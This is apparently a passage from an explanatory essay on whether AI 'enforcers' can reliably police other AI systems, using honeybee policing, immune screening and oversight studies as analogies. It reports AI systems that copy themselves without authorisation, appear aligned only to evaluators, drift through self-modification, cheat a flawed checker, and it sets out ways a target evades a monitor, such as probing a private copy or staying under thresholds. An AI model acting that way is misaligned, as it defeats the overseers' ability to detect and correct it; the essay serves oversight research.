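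The reply argues this without data. The statistical part requires no data because it follows from the arithmetic of rare events. The claim that evaluation will "inevitably" be phenotypic is a forecast, and better ways of examining the inside of AI systems could prove it wrong.

Müller and colleagues cite experiments on how near open selection might be. In one, AI systems copied themselves without an explicit instruction to do so. In another, they copied themselves without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in their host machines. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that evolution did not produce these abilities. The experiments are evidence that AI systems could escape human breeding, but not that any population has done so and begun to evolve.

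Boudry concedes in *What Does AI Want?* that we judge AI systems by surface features, calling this "probably true, and not without risk". He defends the practice by arguing that nearly all breeding worked this way until genetic engineering and embryo selection gave people direct access to genes. Dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics.

Dog breeders succeeded by selecting for outward traits, but they could recover from their mistakes. A dog with a bad temper usually shows it sooner or later, and it can harm only what one dog can reach. The breeder can then remove it and try again. When a developer runs a million copies of one enforcer, they all have the same flaw, and if the flaw matters only in a rare emergency, the first sign of it may be the disaster that the enforcer was there to prevent. Selecting for outward traits works well when faults are common enough to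 see and small enough to survive, but Müller and colleagues are worried about faults that are rare and catastrophic.

Even successfully bred animals and plants have traits that nobody chose. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domestic animals and plants become feral, notes that domestication changes organisms through unintended effects as well as deliberate selection. In *The Selfish Machine*, an essay based on his work with Friederich, Boudry (2025) observes that thousands of years of breeding haven't fully removed wolf instincts from dogs, which still bite occasionally, and that docile cattle still struggle when people try to kill them. He doesn't expect AI systems to have this kind of survival instinct, because they have no wild ancestors.

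Language models learned instead from text written by people with ordinary human faults. When models seem to deceive or blackmail people, Boudry attributes it to their skill at continuing a story, which leads them to produce deception where the context makes it fitting. If he is right, current models don't deceive in order to survive, which is reassuring about their motives. But they could still be unreliable enforcers, because a model can behave honestly through ordinary testing and then deceive when an unusual situation resembles a story in which deception fits.

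Much of the July exchange is about whether this should be called "deception". Boudry reserves the word for false signals that help the deceiver survive or reproduce. A moth with misleading wing patterns deceives in this sense without knowing it, because the patterns helped its ancestors leave offspring. He argues that a deployed language model does not, because its future copying does not depend on whether it fools anyone. That is doubtful when developers select models by test results, since they are more likely to keep a version whose misleading answers raise its score. As with the moth, this does not require the model to want anything.

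*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models this possibility mathematically, with four heritable types of AI: self-directed systems, which openly pursue their own ends; compliant systems; "display" systems, which only appear aligned to the people evaluating them; and "escape" systems, which copy themselves through channels that people don't control. People penalise self-directed systems when they detect them. Display and escape systems avoid the penalty altogether, and in the simplest case the fastest-growing type wins. A penalty can therefore eliminate open self-direction without making compliance common. Misjudgements weaken the penalty further, because some self-directed systems go unpunished and some compliant ones are punished.

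The model shows what follows if display systems exist and pass their good appearance on to their copies, but it provides no evidence of how common they are. It also exposes a weak point in Boudry's claim that deception is bad for an AI system's prospects because companies retrain models that show it. Such retraining selects only against the deception that companies notice.

The two sides also disagree about what to do while the facts are uncertain. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm, and cites the countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots when COVID itself caused far more of them. This disagreement is about values as much as evidence. Caution could justify either deploying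 an AI enforcer or holding it back, because it is risky to deploy one that nobody has properly checked, and also risky to leave harmful AI systems unpoliced until someone has checked it.

Even Boudry, the most sceptical participant in the debate, wants AI enforcers. If some AI systems do go feral, he writes, people will need "docile and fully domesticated AIs" to hunt them down. His reassurance about feral AI therefore depends partly on people being able to tell which of their own systems are docile. Müller and colleagues doubt that anyone can tell this from behaviour alone.

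### A call for measurable thresholds

The difference between breeding and open selection is of little use to a regulator who can't tell which is happening. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, make this complaint in another letter to *PNAS* and propose that developers assess five properties of any system of AI agents. An ordinary monitoring system could have all of them:

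| Property to assess | What it could look like in an AI enforcer |
|---|---|
| Starting new copies without human action | It launches extra copies of itself when alerts increase |
| Features that persist from copy to copy | New copies load the notes and tools of earlier ones |
| A source of variation | It rewrites its own instructions for spotting fraud |
| Selection pressure | The operator keeps the versions with the fewest complaints |
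| Access to the outside world | It can run commands and use cloud accounts |

Rana and Singh also want developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records showing where each version's instructions, memory, tools and training rewards came from. They would allow release only under fixed conditions. The system could not obtain cloud computing by itself or deploy itself unsupervised. Developers would have to sign every variant and be able to revoke it, and an independent log would record risky actions. The system would also have to pass shutdown tests, specified in advance, under conditions unlike those in training.

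An inspector could check most of these conditions directly, which is a real improvement on asking whether a system is "close" to evolving. But the proposal contains no figures for how much copying or variation is too much, and no trial showing that the five properties predict trouble. The conditions also reveal much more about whether people still control an enforcer's reproduction than about what the enforcer is disposed to do. Enforcer B could meet every one of them, with a complete lineage record and a valid signature. Even the shutdown tests judge an enforcer by its behaviour, although testing it in deliberately unfamiliar conditions is more informative than testing it in routine ones.

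### Checking what training has installed

Isolation before release has the same problem. According to *Evolving AI* (2026), a blog post on the April article, Müller and his colleagues recommend running evolving systems in a sealed environment and releasing the results only after people have tested and understood them. The blogger doubts that this is enough, because a deceptive system might seem safe until its release. Testing in isolation limits the damage a bad enforcer can do during the test, but only understanding the system, which the recommendation also requires, would distinguish A from B.

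Genetics provided that kind of understanding for animals. The closest equivalent for AI is the attempt to read a model's internal workings instead of inferring them from its answers. Boudry and Friederich mention early progress, including work at Anthropic in 2023 that broke a language model's internal activity into more readable parts. If such methods could show whether an enforcer is tracking harm to customers or the likely opinion of a reviewer, developers could choose between A and B before the 500 small overcharges appeared. Until then, the best substitute is to have people who did not train the enforcer search for cases in which the intended disposition and its likely imitations would give different answers.

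The evolutionary benefit that produced policing in honeybees also maintains it without human help, and policing would fade if that benefit disappeared. A designed enforcer doesn't need to benefit from its work, so an AI system could go on protecting people from whom it gains nothing. But this means people can no longer infer its disposition from what it stands to gain, and have to verify what their training instilled in it.

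## What happens when enforcers can rewrite themselves?

When people verify an enforcer's disposition, they learn only about the version they examined. This hardly matters with bees, because next year's workers will police much as this year's do, but an AI enforcer that can rewrite itself may have changed within a week.

A worker honeybee cannot rewrite the inherited behaviour that leads her to eat other workers' eggs. Her behaviour may vary with her age or the season, but she rarely leaves offspring, and nothing she experiences alters the genes the queen passes on. A mutation that weakened policing would have to spread through new queens and males over many generations, and natural selection could act against it in each one.

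Developers can retrain an AI enforcer or give it new instructions in a day, and some AI systems also change themselves as they work. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, divides what can change into the model's learned numbers, its memory, its tools and skills, and its workflow, which determines what happens next and which agent does it. For an enforcer that screens payments, retraining would change its learned numbers, a saved note that a certain supplier is reliable would change its memory, and a new rule about which alerts reach a human would change its workflow. Its owners might also ask it to build its successor.

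### Inheriting what an earlier version learned

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that AI could evolve faster than living things because AI systems can pass on traits they acquired during use and can improve by design instead of waiting for a useful random mutation. A guard dog that learns how a wolf gets past the fence cannot pass this on to her pups through her genes, but an AI enforcer that discovers a new kind of fraud can save a description of it that every other copy can load within minutes.

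AI systems could also take improvements from elsewhere. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) explains how Müller and his colleagues compare AI systems to bacteria, which can pick up ready-made genes. An AI system could similarly find existing code and add it to itself. Improvements can also come from people. *Instrumental succession* likens the first stage of a language model's training to the inheritance of acquired characteristics, because the model absorbs words and phrases in proportion to how often people use them.

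Biologists call this kind of inheritance Lamarckian. *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* (Luo, Miras and colleagues, 2023) tested its effect on simulated robots whose bodies and controllers both evolved. Robots that inherited part of what their parents' controllers had learned performed better from the start than robots that did not, because their controllers suited their bodies better. However, the experimenters had set the goal. Inherited learning speeds up progress towards whatever selection rewards, which for an AI enforcer could be real protection or merely reassuring reports.

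Keeping the enforcer fixed would avoid unwanted changes, but harmful AI systems can change as quickly as an enforcer that rewrites itself, so a fixed enforcer would soon meet frauds it could not recognise. Animals have a similar problem with viruses and bacteria, which go through many generations within one animal's life. Vertebrates cope partly because some of their immune cells evolve inside the body.

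### Antibodies that improve within weeks

Antibodies are proteins that stick to invaders, blocking them or marking them for destruction. The cells that make them, B cells, each produce antibodies of a single shape, which they assemble by shuffling segments of DNA. The body therefore has an enormous variety of shapes before any infection, and a few of them will usually stick loosely to a new virus. Those few then improve:

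1. A B cell whose antibody sticks to the virus multiplies in a lymph node or the spleen, within a cluster of cells called a germinal centre.
2. As the cell divides, an enzyme causes mutations in its antibody genes, at a rate of about one per thousand DNA letters in each division. This is roughly a million times the normal rate.
3. The mutated cells compete for pieces of the virus held in the germinal centre. A cell with a better antibody picks up more and displays fragments of them on its surface.
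4. Helper T cells that recognise these fragments send survival signals to the B cells displaying the most. B cells that get too little help die.
5. The survivors divide and mutate again, or leave to produce antibodies.

After several weeks, the antibodies may bind the virus tens or hundreds of times more tightly than the originals. The mutations fall mainly in the antibody genes, so what the cell recognises changes much faster than how it works. When the enzyme damages other genes, the cell can become a lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system.

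A mutation can also make an antibody stick to the body's own tissue. Helper T cells guard against this. A B cell whose antibody has switched to one of the body's proteins displays fragments of that protein, and usually no helper T cell recognises them, so the B cell dies. This works only because the body has already destroyed most of the T cells that would have responded.

### How the body screens T cells

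T cells mature in the thymus, a gland behind the breastbone. They too assemble their receptors by shuffling DNA, so many receptors are useless and some are dangerous, and the thymus screens for both. To survive, a developing T cell must bind at least weakly to the molecules on which the body's cells display protein fragments, and most fail. The thymus also exposes T cells to fragments of the body's own proteins. Most T cells that bind strongly to these fragments die, though some become regulatory T cells, which restrain other immune cells. Only a few per cent of developing T cells leave the thymus.

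For this to work, the thymus has to contain samples of proteins that normally occur elsewhere, such as insulin from the pancreas. A gene called AIRE makes some thymus cells produce small amounts of them. In people who inherit two faulty copies of the gene, T cells leave the thymus without being exposed to many of these proteins, and the immune system may later destroy hormone-producing glands. Doctors call this disease autoimmune polyendocrine syndrome type 1.

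Even a healthy thymus fails to remove some self-reactive T cells, which regulatory T cells normally suppress. Babies who lack working regulatory T cells because of a mutation in the FOXP3 gene develop severe autoimmune disease, often including diabetes.

B cells can also get past their safeguard. In rheumatic fever, which can follow a streptococcal throat infection, some antibodies against the bacterium also bind to heart tissue. A B cell making such an antibody displays fragments of the bacterium, so helper T cells support it as they would any useful B cell. The T cells respond to the fragments and can't detect what else the antibody binds to.

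### Testing each new version of an enforcer

The immune system can tolerate rapid change in B cells because each new version needs a signal from T cells, which the body has screened against its own tissue. In mammals, T cells do not keep mutating their receptors as B cells do, so a T cell that passed screening in the thymus keeps the receptor that passed.

Developers could arrange something similar for an AI enforcer. A company might let its payment enforcer update its descriptions of fraud as often as needed, but not the instructions that define whom it protects. Before each new version was used, a separate system would test it on stored examples of known frauds, which it must block, and honest payments, which it must leave alone. The enforcer could not edit these examples. The test would catch versions that had become too lax or too strict. If developers tested only on frauds, they would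 repeat the mistake in rheumatic fever by approving a version that caught every fraud but also blocked people's wages.

The immune system has some advantages that the company would lack. The body makes its own proteins and can expose T cells to a large share of them, but nobody has a complete collection of honest payments, and customers keep finding new reasons to pay each other. A T cell also can't detect that it is being tested in the thymus and behave well only until it leaves. The body can reject more than nine in ten candidate T cells because it produces them easily and in huge numbers, while a developer that has spent weeks on one update will be more reluctant to discard it.

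### The arithmetic of drift

Even good tests miss some faults, and the more often an enforcer is modified, the more likely it is that one will be missed. Suppose each modification has a 0.1% chance of removing an enforcer's disposition to enforce, and that nothing restores it. After 1,000 modifications, 37% of enforcers (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) would still have the disposition. If tests catch 90% of the losses, and developers discard the versions that fail, the chance of an undetected loss falls to 0.01% per modification, and 90% of enforcers (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) would still have it.

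| Modifications | No checks | Checks catch 90% of losses | Checks catch 99% of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 61% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 37% | 90% |

Checks that catch 90% of losses therefore make the disposition last ten times as many modifications, but they don't make it permanent. How much time that is depends on how often the enforcer is modified: 1,000 modifications take a millennium at one a year and six weeks at one an hour. The 0.1% is only an illustration. Nobody has measured the true rate for an AI enforcer, and the rate would surely differ between a spelling correction in a prompt and a full round of retraining.

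The calculation assumes that every modification carries the same risk, independent of earlier ones. This is doubtful for self-modification, because each version helps produce the next, and a slightly weakened enforcer may be worse at judging further changes. If each modification raised the risk at the next one by a thousandth of its value, the share surviving 1,000 unchecked modifications would fall from 37% to about 18%.

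Reading the result as a share of enforcers also assumes that lineages change separately. With 1,000 separate lineages and no checks, about 370 would still be enforcing at the end, and they could watch the rest. If one company sends the same 1,000 updates to every copy, there is only one lineage. The average is the same, but now either every copy still enforces (a 37% chance) or none does (63%). Even with checks, the chance of losing them all is about 10%. With ten separately updated lineages, the chance of losing all ten is about 1% even without checks, though it would be higher if the lineages shared blind spots.

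Selection could make the losses worse. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's summary, Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect control on reproduction selects most strongly for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. If lax enforcers cost less to run and operators copy them more, the lax versions that pass the checks will multiply. Müller and colleagues therefore want human control of AI reproduction to be central and complete. The table partly supports their worry, but it also shows that imperfect checks are far better than none.

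### Can a system prove that its successor is safe?

A proof would remove the need to rely on odds. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, explores this possibility by considering an agent that acts only if it can prove, within a formal system of logic, that the action serves its goal. Such agents would "tile" if each could approve a successor much like itself, as identical tiles cover a floor.

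The agent cannot list everything its successor will do, so it needs a general argument that the successor's actions will be safe. It could argue that the successor will act only after proving that an action is safe, and that whatever the successor proves is true. But the agent cannot establish the second premise for a successor that uses the same logic.

The reason is Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic. It states that if a system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true", it can also prove S itself. A system that proved all its own proofs trustworthy would prove that conditional for every S, including 0 = 1. It could then prove that 0 = 1, so it would be inconsistent.

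An agent can still approve a successor with a weaker logic. Suppose the first agent has ordinary arithmetic plus 100 assumptions, each stating that the system below it is sound. It can approve a successor with 99 of these assumptions, which can approve one with 98, and so on until the last agent has no grounds for approving another. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

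Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two partial ways around the problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes these as endless sequences of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. The paper proposes another approach based on whether a statement is "assertible" instead of whether it is true, and discusses letting a machine rewrite only certain parts of its own code. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered the puzzle only partly solved, and left open how agents that reason with probabilities should judge their successors.

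This last gap matters most for real AI systems. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that AI has succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning, and that a proof about the outside world is no more reliable than a statistical calculation because it depends on assumed probabilities. An enforcer built on a language model doesn't choose its modifications by proving theorems, and the Löbian obstacle gives no estimate of how often its successors would go wrong. The obstacle rules out one kind of guarantee, in which a system uses its own logic to certify a successor as strong as itself. An outside checker can use a stronger logic or a separate set of tests.

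Later work has studied an agent's preferences about its successors. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved that an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its beliefs are coherent and it knows all their logical consequences. No real system knows all of these consequences. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this condition by letting the agent misjudge what its future self will choose. The error carries over to the result without growing, but unless it shrinks to zero as the agent learns, the agent may always see some advantage in changing itself. These results concern only an agent's own reasons for modifying itself, so they don't protect against a developer's careless update or changes that build up as a by-product of ordinary work.

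### Agents that learn from their own experience

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) examined changes of this second kind. It followed agents that accumulated experience over up to 800 steps, and found that they became less safe even when all the experience came from harmless tasks. The main cause was experience that emphasised carrying out tasks, and agents behaved less safely as this emphasis grew stronger. A plausible explanation is that a long record of completed tasks makes an agent more inclined to complete the next one, even when it ought to refuse. That would be a serious weakness in an enforcer, whose job is largely to stop things.

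*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) finds reports of agents becoming less safe, whether they changed their models, memory, tools or workflows. Almost all of this evidence comes from text and code. The exception is SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen. Its rate of unsafe completions on the RiOSWorld test rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. The survey leaves open whether an agent can stay safe when humans have no say in its goals, feedback, updates or actions.

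Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, claim to have settled that question. They argue that a society of AI agents cannot keep evolving, remain isolated from outside correction and stay safe all at once. In their proof, π\* stands for the outputs that human safety standards would favour, and Θₜ for the state of the agents after *t* rounds of learning. In isolation, each state depends only on the one before it, so

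I(π\*; Θₜ₊₁) ≤ I(π\*; Θₜ)

where I measures how much the agents' state reveals about the human standard. The agents therefore cannot gain information about that standard while they are isolated. But the two sides can be equal, so this step allows them to keep everything they started with.

Wang and colleagues derive a decline by assuming that safe behaviour becomes less likely whenever a round's training examples contain nothing like it. If the behaviour makes up a fraction P of what the agents produce, the chance that it is missing from N examples is (1 − P)ᴺ. Suppose an enforcer's correct response to some attack appears in 1 of every 1,000 examples on average. A round of 1,000 examples will then lack it 37% of the time, or 90% of the time if it appears in only 1 of every 10,000. An enforcer that learned only from its own routine work could therefore lose its responses to rare emergencies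 first. The premise about how training works is reasonable, but it is still an assumption. Although Wang and colleagues announce an impossibility, their formal conclusion is only that isolated systems "typically" degrade.

The experiment used agents built on Qwen3-8B, a small language model, which evolved for 20 rounds. In one version, a questioner and a solver trained each other. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. The experimenters gave the agents 50 harmful requests, disguised to get past the model's refusals, and scored the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. The average harm score rose from 3.6 to 4.1 in the training version. In the memory version, it rose more slowly, but truthfulness fell faster.

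Both versions got worse, but Wang and colleagues report no comparison group that evolved with outside correction. The extra training or accumulated memory may therefore have caused the decline, and might have done so even if someone outside had been correcting the agents. Their other evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where agents joined an invented lobster religion and encouraged one another's calls for AI autonomy. These posts are selected examples, and Wang and colleagues don't measure how safe the same agents were beforehand.

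These experiments measured whether agents did harmful things or gave false answers, not whether they kept a disposition to police other agents. The results therefore support the general worry about drift but don't provide a rate for the table.

Wang and colleagues propose remedies that resemble the immune system's safeguards, but the experiment did not test them. An outside verifier, either a set of rules or a human reviewer, would remove unsafe material before the agents learned from it. Developers would also periodically compare the agents with their original version and restore a saved version if the agents had drifted too far.

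Restoring a saved version may also fail to remove the fault. Chen and colleagues point out that harmless information can become unsafe when an agent reuses it more widely than intended. Suppose that during maintenance an enforcer saves a note to ignore alerts from one server that night. Later it summarises its notes into a standing rule that the server's alerts are unimportant, and shares the rule with other enforcers. Deleting the note or restoring the first enforcer doesn't remove the rule from the others. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing faults that derive from an earlier one, or on whether a fault returns once a repaired agent starts learning again.

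## Can an enforcer police an AI more capable than itself?

An enforcer that keeps its disposition through every update can still fail because its target outwits it. Many living enforcers don't face this problem. A worker honeybee polices other workers, an immune cell kills cells from the same body, and a male cleaner fish is larger than the female he chases. These enforcers also respond to a sign, such as a smell or a fragment of protein, that is easy to check and that most cheaters can't fake, so they don't have to work out what a cheater is doing.

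### How a worker recognises an egg

Biologists have long suspected that a queen honeybee marks her eggs with a chemical and that workers eat any egg without it. The leading candidate was the secretion of the Dufour's gland, near the sting. In queens, this secretion contains compounds called esters, which workers in a colony with a queen normally don't produce.

Experiments have mostly counted against this idea. *Reassessing the role of the honeybee (Apis mellifera) Dufour's gland* (Martin, Jones and Châline, 2002) found that esters could delay the removal of worker-laid eggs, but for no more than 20 hours and only in far larger amounts than eggs naturally carry. Hydrocarbons from the gland made no difference. Katzav-Gozansky, Soroker and Hefetz (2002) found only minute amounts of the queen's esters on eggs. Workers can clearly tell the eggs apart, but biologists don't know how. *Reproductive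 traits and mandibular gland pheromone of anarchistic honey bee workers* (Niu, Pirk and colleagues, 2015) still described the mechanism as undetermined.

A mark helps enforcers only if cheaters can't copy it. The common wasp may have some protection against copying. According to *Reproduction and signals regulating worker policing under identical hormonal control*, a single hormone appears to control both a wasp's fertility and the marks on her eggs. A worker that gave her eggs a queen-like coating might therefore also smell fertile, and her nestmates could detect her. The protection would fail if the two traits evolved to vary separately.

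Some enforcers may not need a sign of wrongdoing. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* suggests that workers of this species may destroy any egg that doesn't match the ones they know.

### Anarchistic honeybees

In April 1999, a novice beekeeper in Widnes, England, asked an internet newsgroup why young bees were growing in a part of the hive that the queen couldn't enter. Châline, Ratnieks and Burke (2002), in *Anarchy in the UK*, tested 96 male pupae from there. At least 95 were workers' sons, and at least 19 workers had produced them. Biologists call such colonies anarchistic, and they make up perhaps one in 1,000 to 10,000. About 1 in 100 of their workers has fully active ovaries, whereas only about 1 worker in 10,000 lays eggs in an ordinary colony.

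The eggs of anarchistic workers are harder to detect. Oldroyd and Ratnieks (2000), in *Evolution of worker sterility in honey-bees (Apis mellifera)*, found that few ordinary worker-laid eggs lasted more than two hours in a colony with a queen, while those of anarchistic workers lasted much longer and in some trials survived as well as the queen's. Anarchistic colonies were also more tolerant of worker-laid eggs from any source.

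Martin, Châline and colleagues (2004), in *Egg marking pheromones of anarchistic worker honeybees (Apis mellifera)*, traced the disguise to queen-like esters that the workers produce in large amounts and apparently transfer to their eggs. But queen-laid eggs generally lack these esters, so the workers' eggs carried something other than the queen's mark that happened to delay removal.

The delay was usually too short for the anarchistic workers' eggs to hatch. Only 7–30% lasted that long, compared with 91–92% of queen-laid eggs. An egg takes three days to hatch, so one that passes an inspection still has to pass many more. The damage is also limited because these eggs develop into males, which can't lay eggs.

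### The Cape honeybee

The Cape honeybee, *Apis mellifera capensis*, lives in the far south of South Africa, and its workers can produce daughters without mating. *Identification of Multiple Loci Associated with Social Parasitism in Honeybees* reports that over 99% of laying workers' eggs develop this way, compared with under 1% in other honeybees. A Cape worker is therefore as closely related to worker-laid eggs as to queen-laid ones, so Beekman, Good and colleagues (2002), in *A non-policing honey bee colony (Apis mellifera capensis)*, expected little or no policing in the bee's own colonies.

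In 1990, beekeepers moved Cape bees to northern South Africa, the home of another subspecies, *A. m. scutellata*, whose workers do police. The Cape workers that have since parasitised colonies there all descend from a single worker. *Parasitic Cape honeybee workers, Apis mellifera capensis, evade policing* (Martin, Beekman and Wossler, 2002) identified two controls that this lineage escapes. The parasites' ovaries develop despite the presence of a queen, which normally keeps workers' ovaries inactive, and the host workers fail to remove the parasites' eggs.

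The parasites reach new colonies by drifting in, actively dispersing, or joining swarms that merge with others, as Neumann and Hepburn (2002) describe in *Behavioural basis for social parasitism of Cape honeybees (Apis mellifera capensis)*. They produce secretions like a queen's, so the hosts treat them as queens. The real queen is lost, and the colony dwindles and dies. By 2019, according to Neumann and Pirk in *Increased response to sequential infections of honeybee, Apis mellifera scutellata, colonies*, the lineage had spread over about 275,000 square kilometres and was destroying thousands of colonies a year.

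Nothing had ended the damage by then, but host workers limit it by attacking parasites and throwing them out. Neumann and Pirk put 50 young workers of the parasitic lineage into each of four small colonies, along with ordinary Cape workers and unrelated workers of the hosts' own subspecies. They removed the survivors after ten days and repeated the test 36 hours later with new bees. The average daily loss of the parasitic lineage doubled from 19.7% in the first round to 39.4% in the second. A Cape worker needs about six and a half days before it can lay eggs, and most of the parasitic workers did not last that long.

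The colonies also removed bees of their own subspecies faster in the second round, so part of the change may have been greater hostility to all newcomers. The experiment used only four colonies, and it doesn't explain why so many colonies in the field still die. One likely reason is that a single surviving parasite can produce daughters that also lay eggs.

The same applies to AI systems that can copy themselves. Suppose an enforcer stops 99% of the copies. If each system makes 50 copies before the enforcer acts, half a copy survives on average and the population dies out. If each makes 200, an average of two survive and the population doubles every round. So an enforcer that is good enough against targets that can't copy themselves may fail badly against those that can.

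### Skill, speed and knowledge of the enforcer

The eggs of the anarchistic workers and the Cape lineage escaped policing without any planning, and no worker could learn from a rejected egg how to lay one that would be accepted. A capable AI system could work out what its enforcer looks for and change its behaviour accordingly. How much this helps depends on whether the system's advantage is in skill, speed or knowledge of the enforcer, and the system can have any of these without the others.

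A more skilled target can do harm that the enforcer doesn't recognise even when examining it directly. The target might write a program with a flaw too subtle for the enforcer to understand, and giving the enforcer more time may not help.

A faster target can finish doing harm before the enforcer responds, even if the enforcer would have recognised the harm. The Cape worker's hosts have six and a half days to find her. An enforcer that reads the logs once an hour is too late to stop an AI agent that can copy a file of passwords in four seconds.

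A target that knows the enforcer well may not need skill or speed to evade it. If it knows that the enforcer checks only payments above £1,000, it can send £999. A target with a private copy of the enforcer has a much greater advantage, because it can test its plans on the copy first. Suppose each plan has a 5% chance of getting past the enforcer. A target that has to try its plans in the open will probably be caught at the first attempt, but one that can test 50 different plans in private has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of finding at least one that works, if the plans succeed or fail independently.

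Using the same model as both enforcer and target comes close to giving the target a copy of the enforcer, because the target can use its own judgment to predict what would look suspicious. This is a reason to avoid the arrangement even if neither is loyal to the other. The same risk is a reason to keep an enforcer's instructions and test cases secret, though a target that sees enough of the enforcer's decisions may be able to infer them.

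### What a weaker enforcer can use

A weaker enforcer may outnumber its target. Many copies of the enforcer can read different records at once, which helps against a fast target, and can inspect the same work repeatedly, as insect workers do with eggs. Extra copies help much less against a more skilled target, because copies of one model tend to miss the same things.

Better access to records can make up for a lack of skill. An accountant who could never have devised a fraud may still spot it by comparing invoices with bank statements, particularly if the fraudster can't alter the bank's copy. An enforcer could also read an agent's messages, commands and written reasoning. But the records must be accurate and intelligible. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol had the agents' transcripts and still often adopted the agents' point of view. In September 2026, OpenAI reported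 reduced monitorability for its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, meaning that it is harder for observers to tell what the model is doing.

An enforcer that controls the target's computing resources can restrain it without having to win an argument with it. Legumes seem to penalise unproductive bacteria in this way, by reducing their oxygen supply. An enforcer could hold every payment for approval, or cut off an agent's processors and network access, which would remove much of the agent's speed advantage. It could also block whatever it didn't recognise, like an ant that eats any unfamiliar egg. This would stop some harm that the enforcer doesn't understand, but it would also stop honest work. Honeybees can tolerate losing a few of the queen's eggs this way, but a hospital can't always wait for an enforcer to release a blocked order.

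This form of control also works only while the target can't get resources elsewhere, so it fails against an agent that has already copied itself to another company's servers.

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, which helps an enforcer facing a more skilled target. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is correct. An enforcer can therefore demand work in a form it can check, such as a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify line by line. The checker must be sound, and the agents at Google DeepMind cheated by exploiting a flaw in their checker. Showing that work does what someone asked is also easier than showing that it does nothing else. A program can pass all its tests and still contain a hidden instruction that none of them triggers.

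### Measuring oversight across a gap

*Scalable oversight* means the supervision of stronger AI systems by weaker ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well it works by having language models play four games. In each, a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini", which is usually the more capable of the two:

- **Mafia:** Five villagers (Guards) try to identify one secret killer (Houdini) by discussion and voting, while the killer eliminates a player each night.
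- **Debate:** Two debaters (Houdinis) argue opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge (Guard) decides who is right without seeing any source text the question is based on.
- **Backdoor Code:** Houdini alters a working program so that it gives a wrong answer to one chosen input but still passes its original tests. The Guard inspects the program five times and goes by the majority verdict.
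- **Wargames:** Houdini plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, and the Guard plays its monitor. A third model narrates five simulated months and rules on whether the AI got out.

Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each game, using the Elo system from chess. If the ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

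A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning. That chance falls to 24% if the Guard is 200 points behind and to 9% if it is 400 points behind.

They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which answers people prefer. They assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises with general ability, and levels off once there is nothing left to improve. How much a gap in general ability matters in a given game therefore depends on how steeply each side's skill rises.

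In Mafia, both sides improved with general ability, but the villagers improved faster. In Debate and Wargames, the Guards improved while the Houdinis stayed about the same. Houdini gained more than the Guard only in Backdoor Code, because more capable models produced more backdoors that worked. A working backdoor from a strong model was no more likely to fool the Guard than one from a weak model.

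A developer could cover a large capability gap with a chain of models. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose a target is 400 points more capable in general than the first Guard, and that both sides' skill at the game rises point for point with general ability. If the game gives neither side an advantage at equal ability, the Guard has a 9% chance of success in a single step, and splitting the gap into two equal steps lowers this to 6%. If the game gives the Guard a 400-point advantage at equal ability, one step has a 50% chance and two steps have a 58% chance. A chain can therefore help only where the task already favours the enforcer.

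Engels and colleagues used their fitted ratings to estimate the success of the best chain for a target 400 points above the first Guard:

| Game | Guard's skill as models improve | Houdini's skill as models improve | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Roughly flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
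| Wargames | Rises | Roughly flat | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random would be right half the time in Debate, so that figure is less encouraging than it looks. The other three figures are low, but they reflect both the capability gap and how much each game favours one side to begin with. Success generally fell further as the gap widened.

All four percentages are extrapolations. The weakest and strongest of the 14 models that Engels and colleagues used were only 274 points apart, and nobody ran the chains. The calculation also treats a model as trustworthy after one successful step and leaves out any mistake that carries over to the next. Most of the games took place between February and April 2025, and the strongest player was a version of GPT-4o, so the exact figures are a poor guide to systems released in 2026.

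The games also mainly test skill. Players take turns, so Houdini can't win by acting before the Guard responds. In Backdoor Code, it can't test drafts on a copy of the Guard before submitting one. Real targets might be able to do both, while real enforcers might have better records and control over the target's computers. The models played villains because they were instructed to, and describing an escape in a story is much easier than carrying one out.

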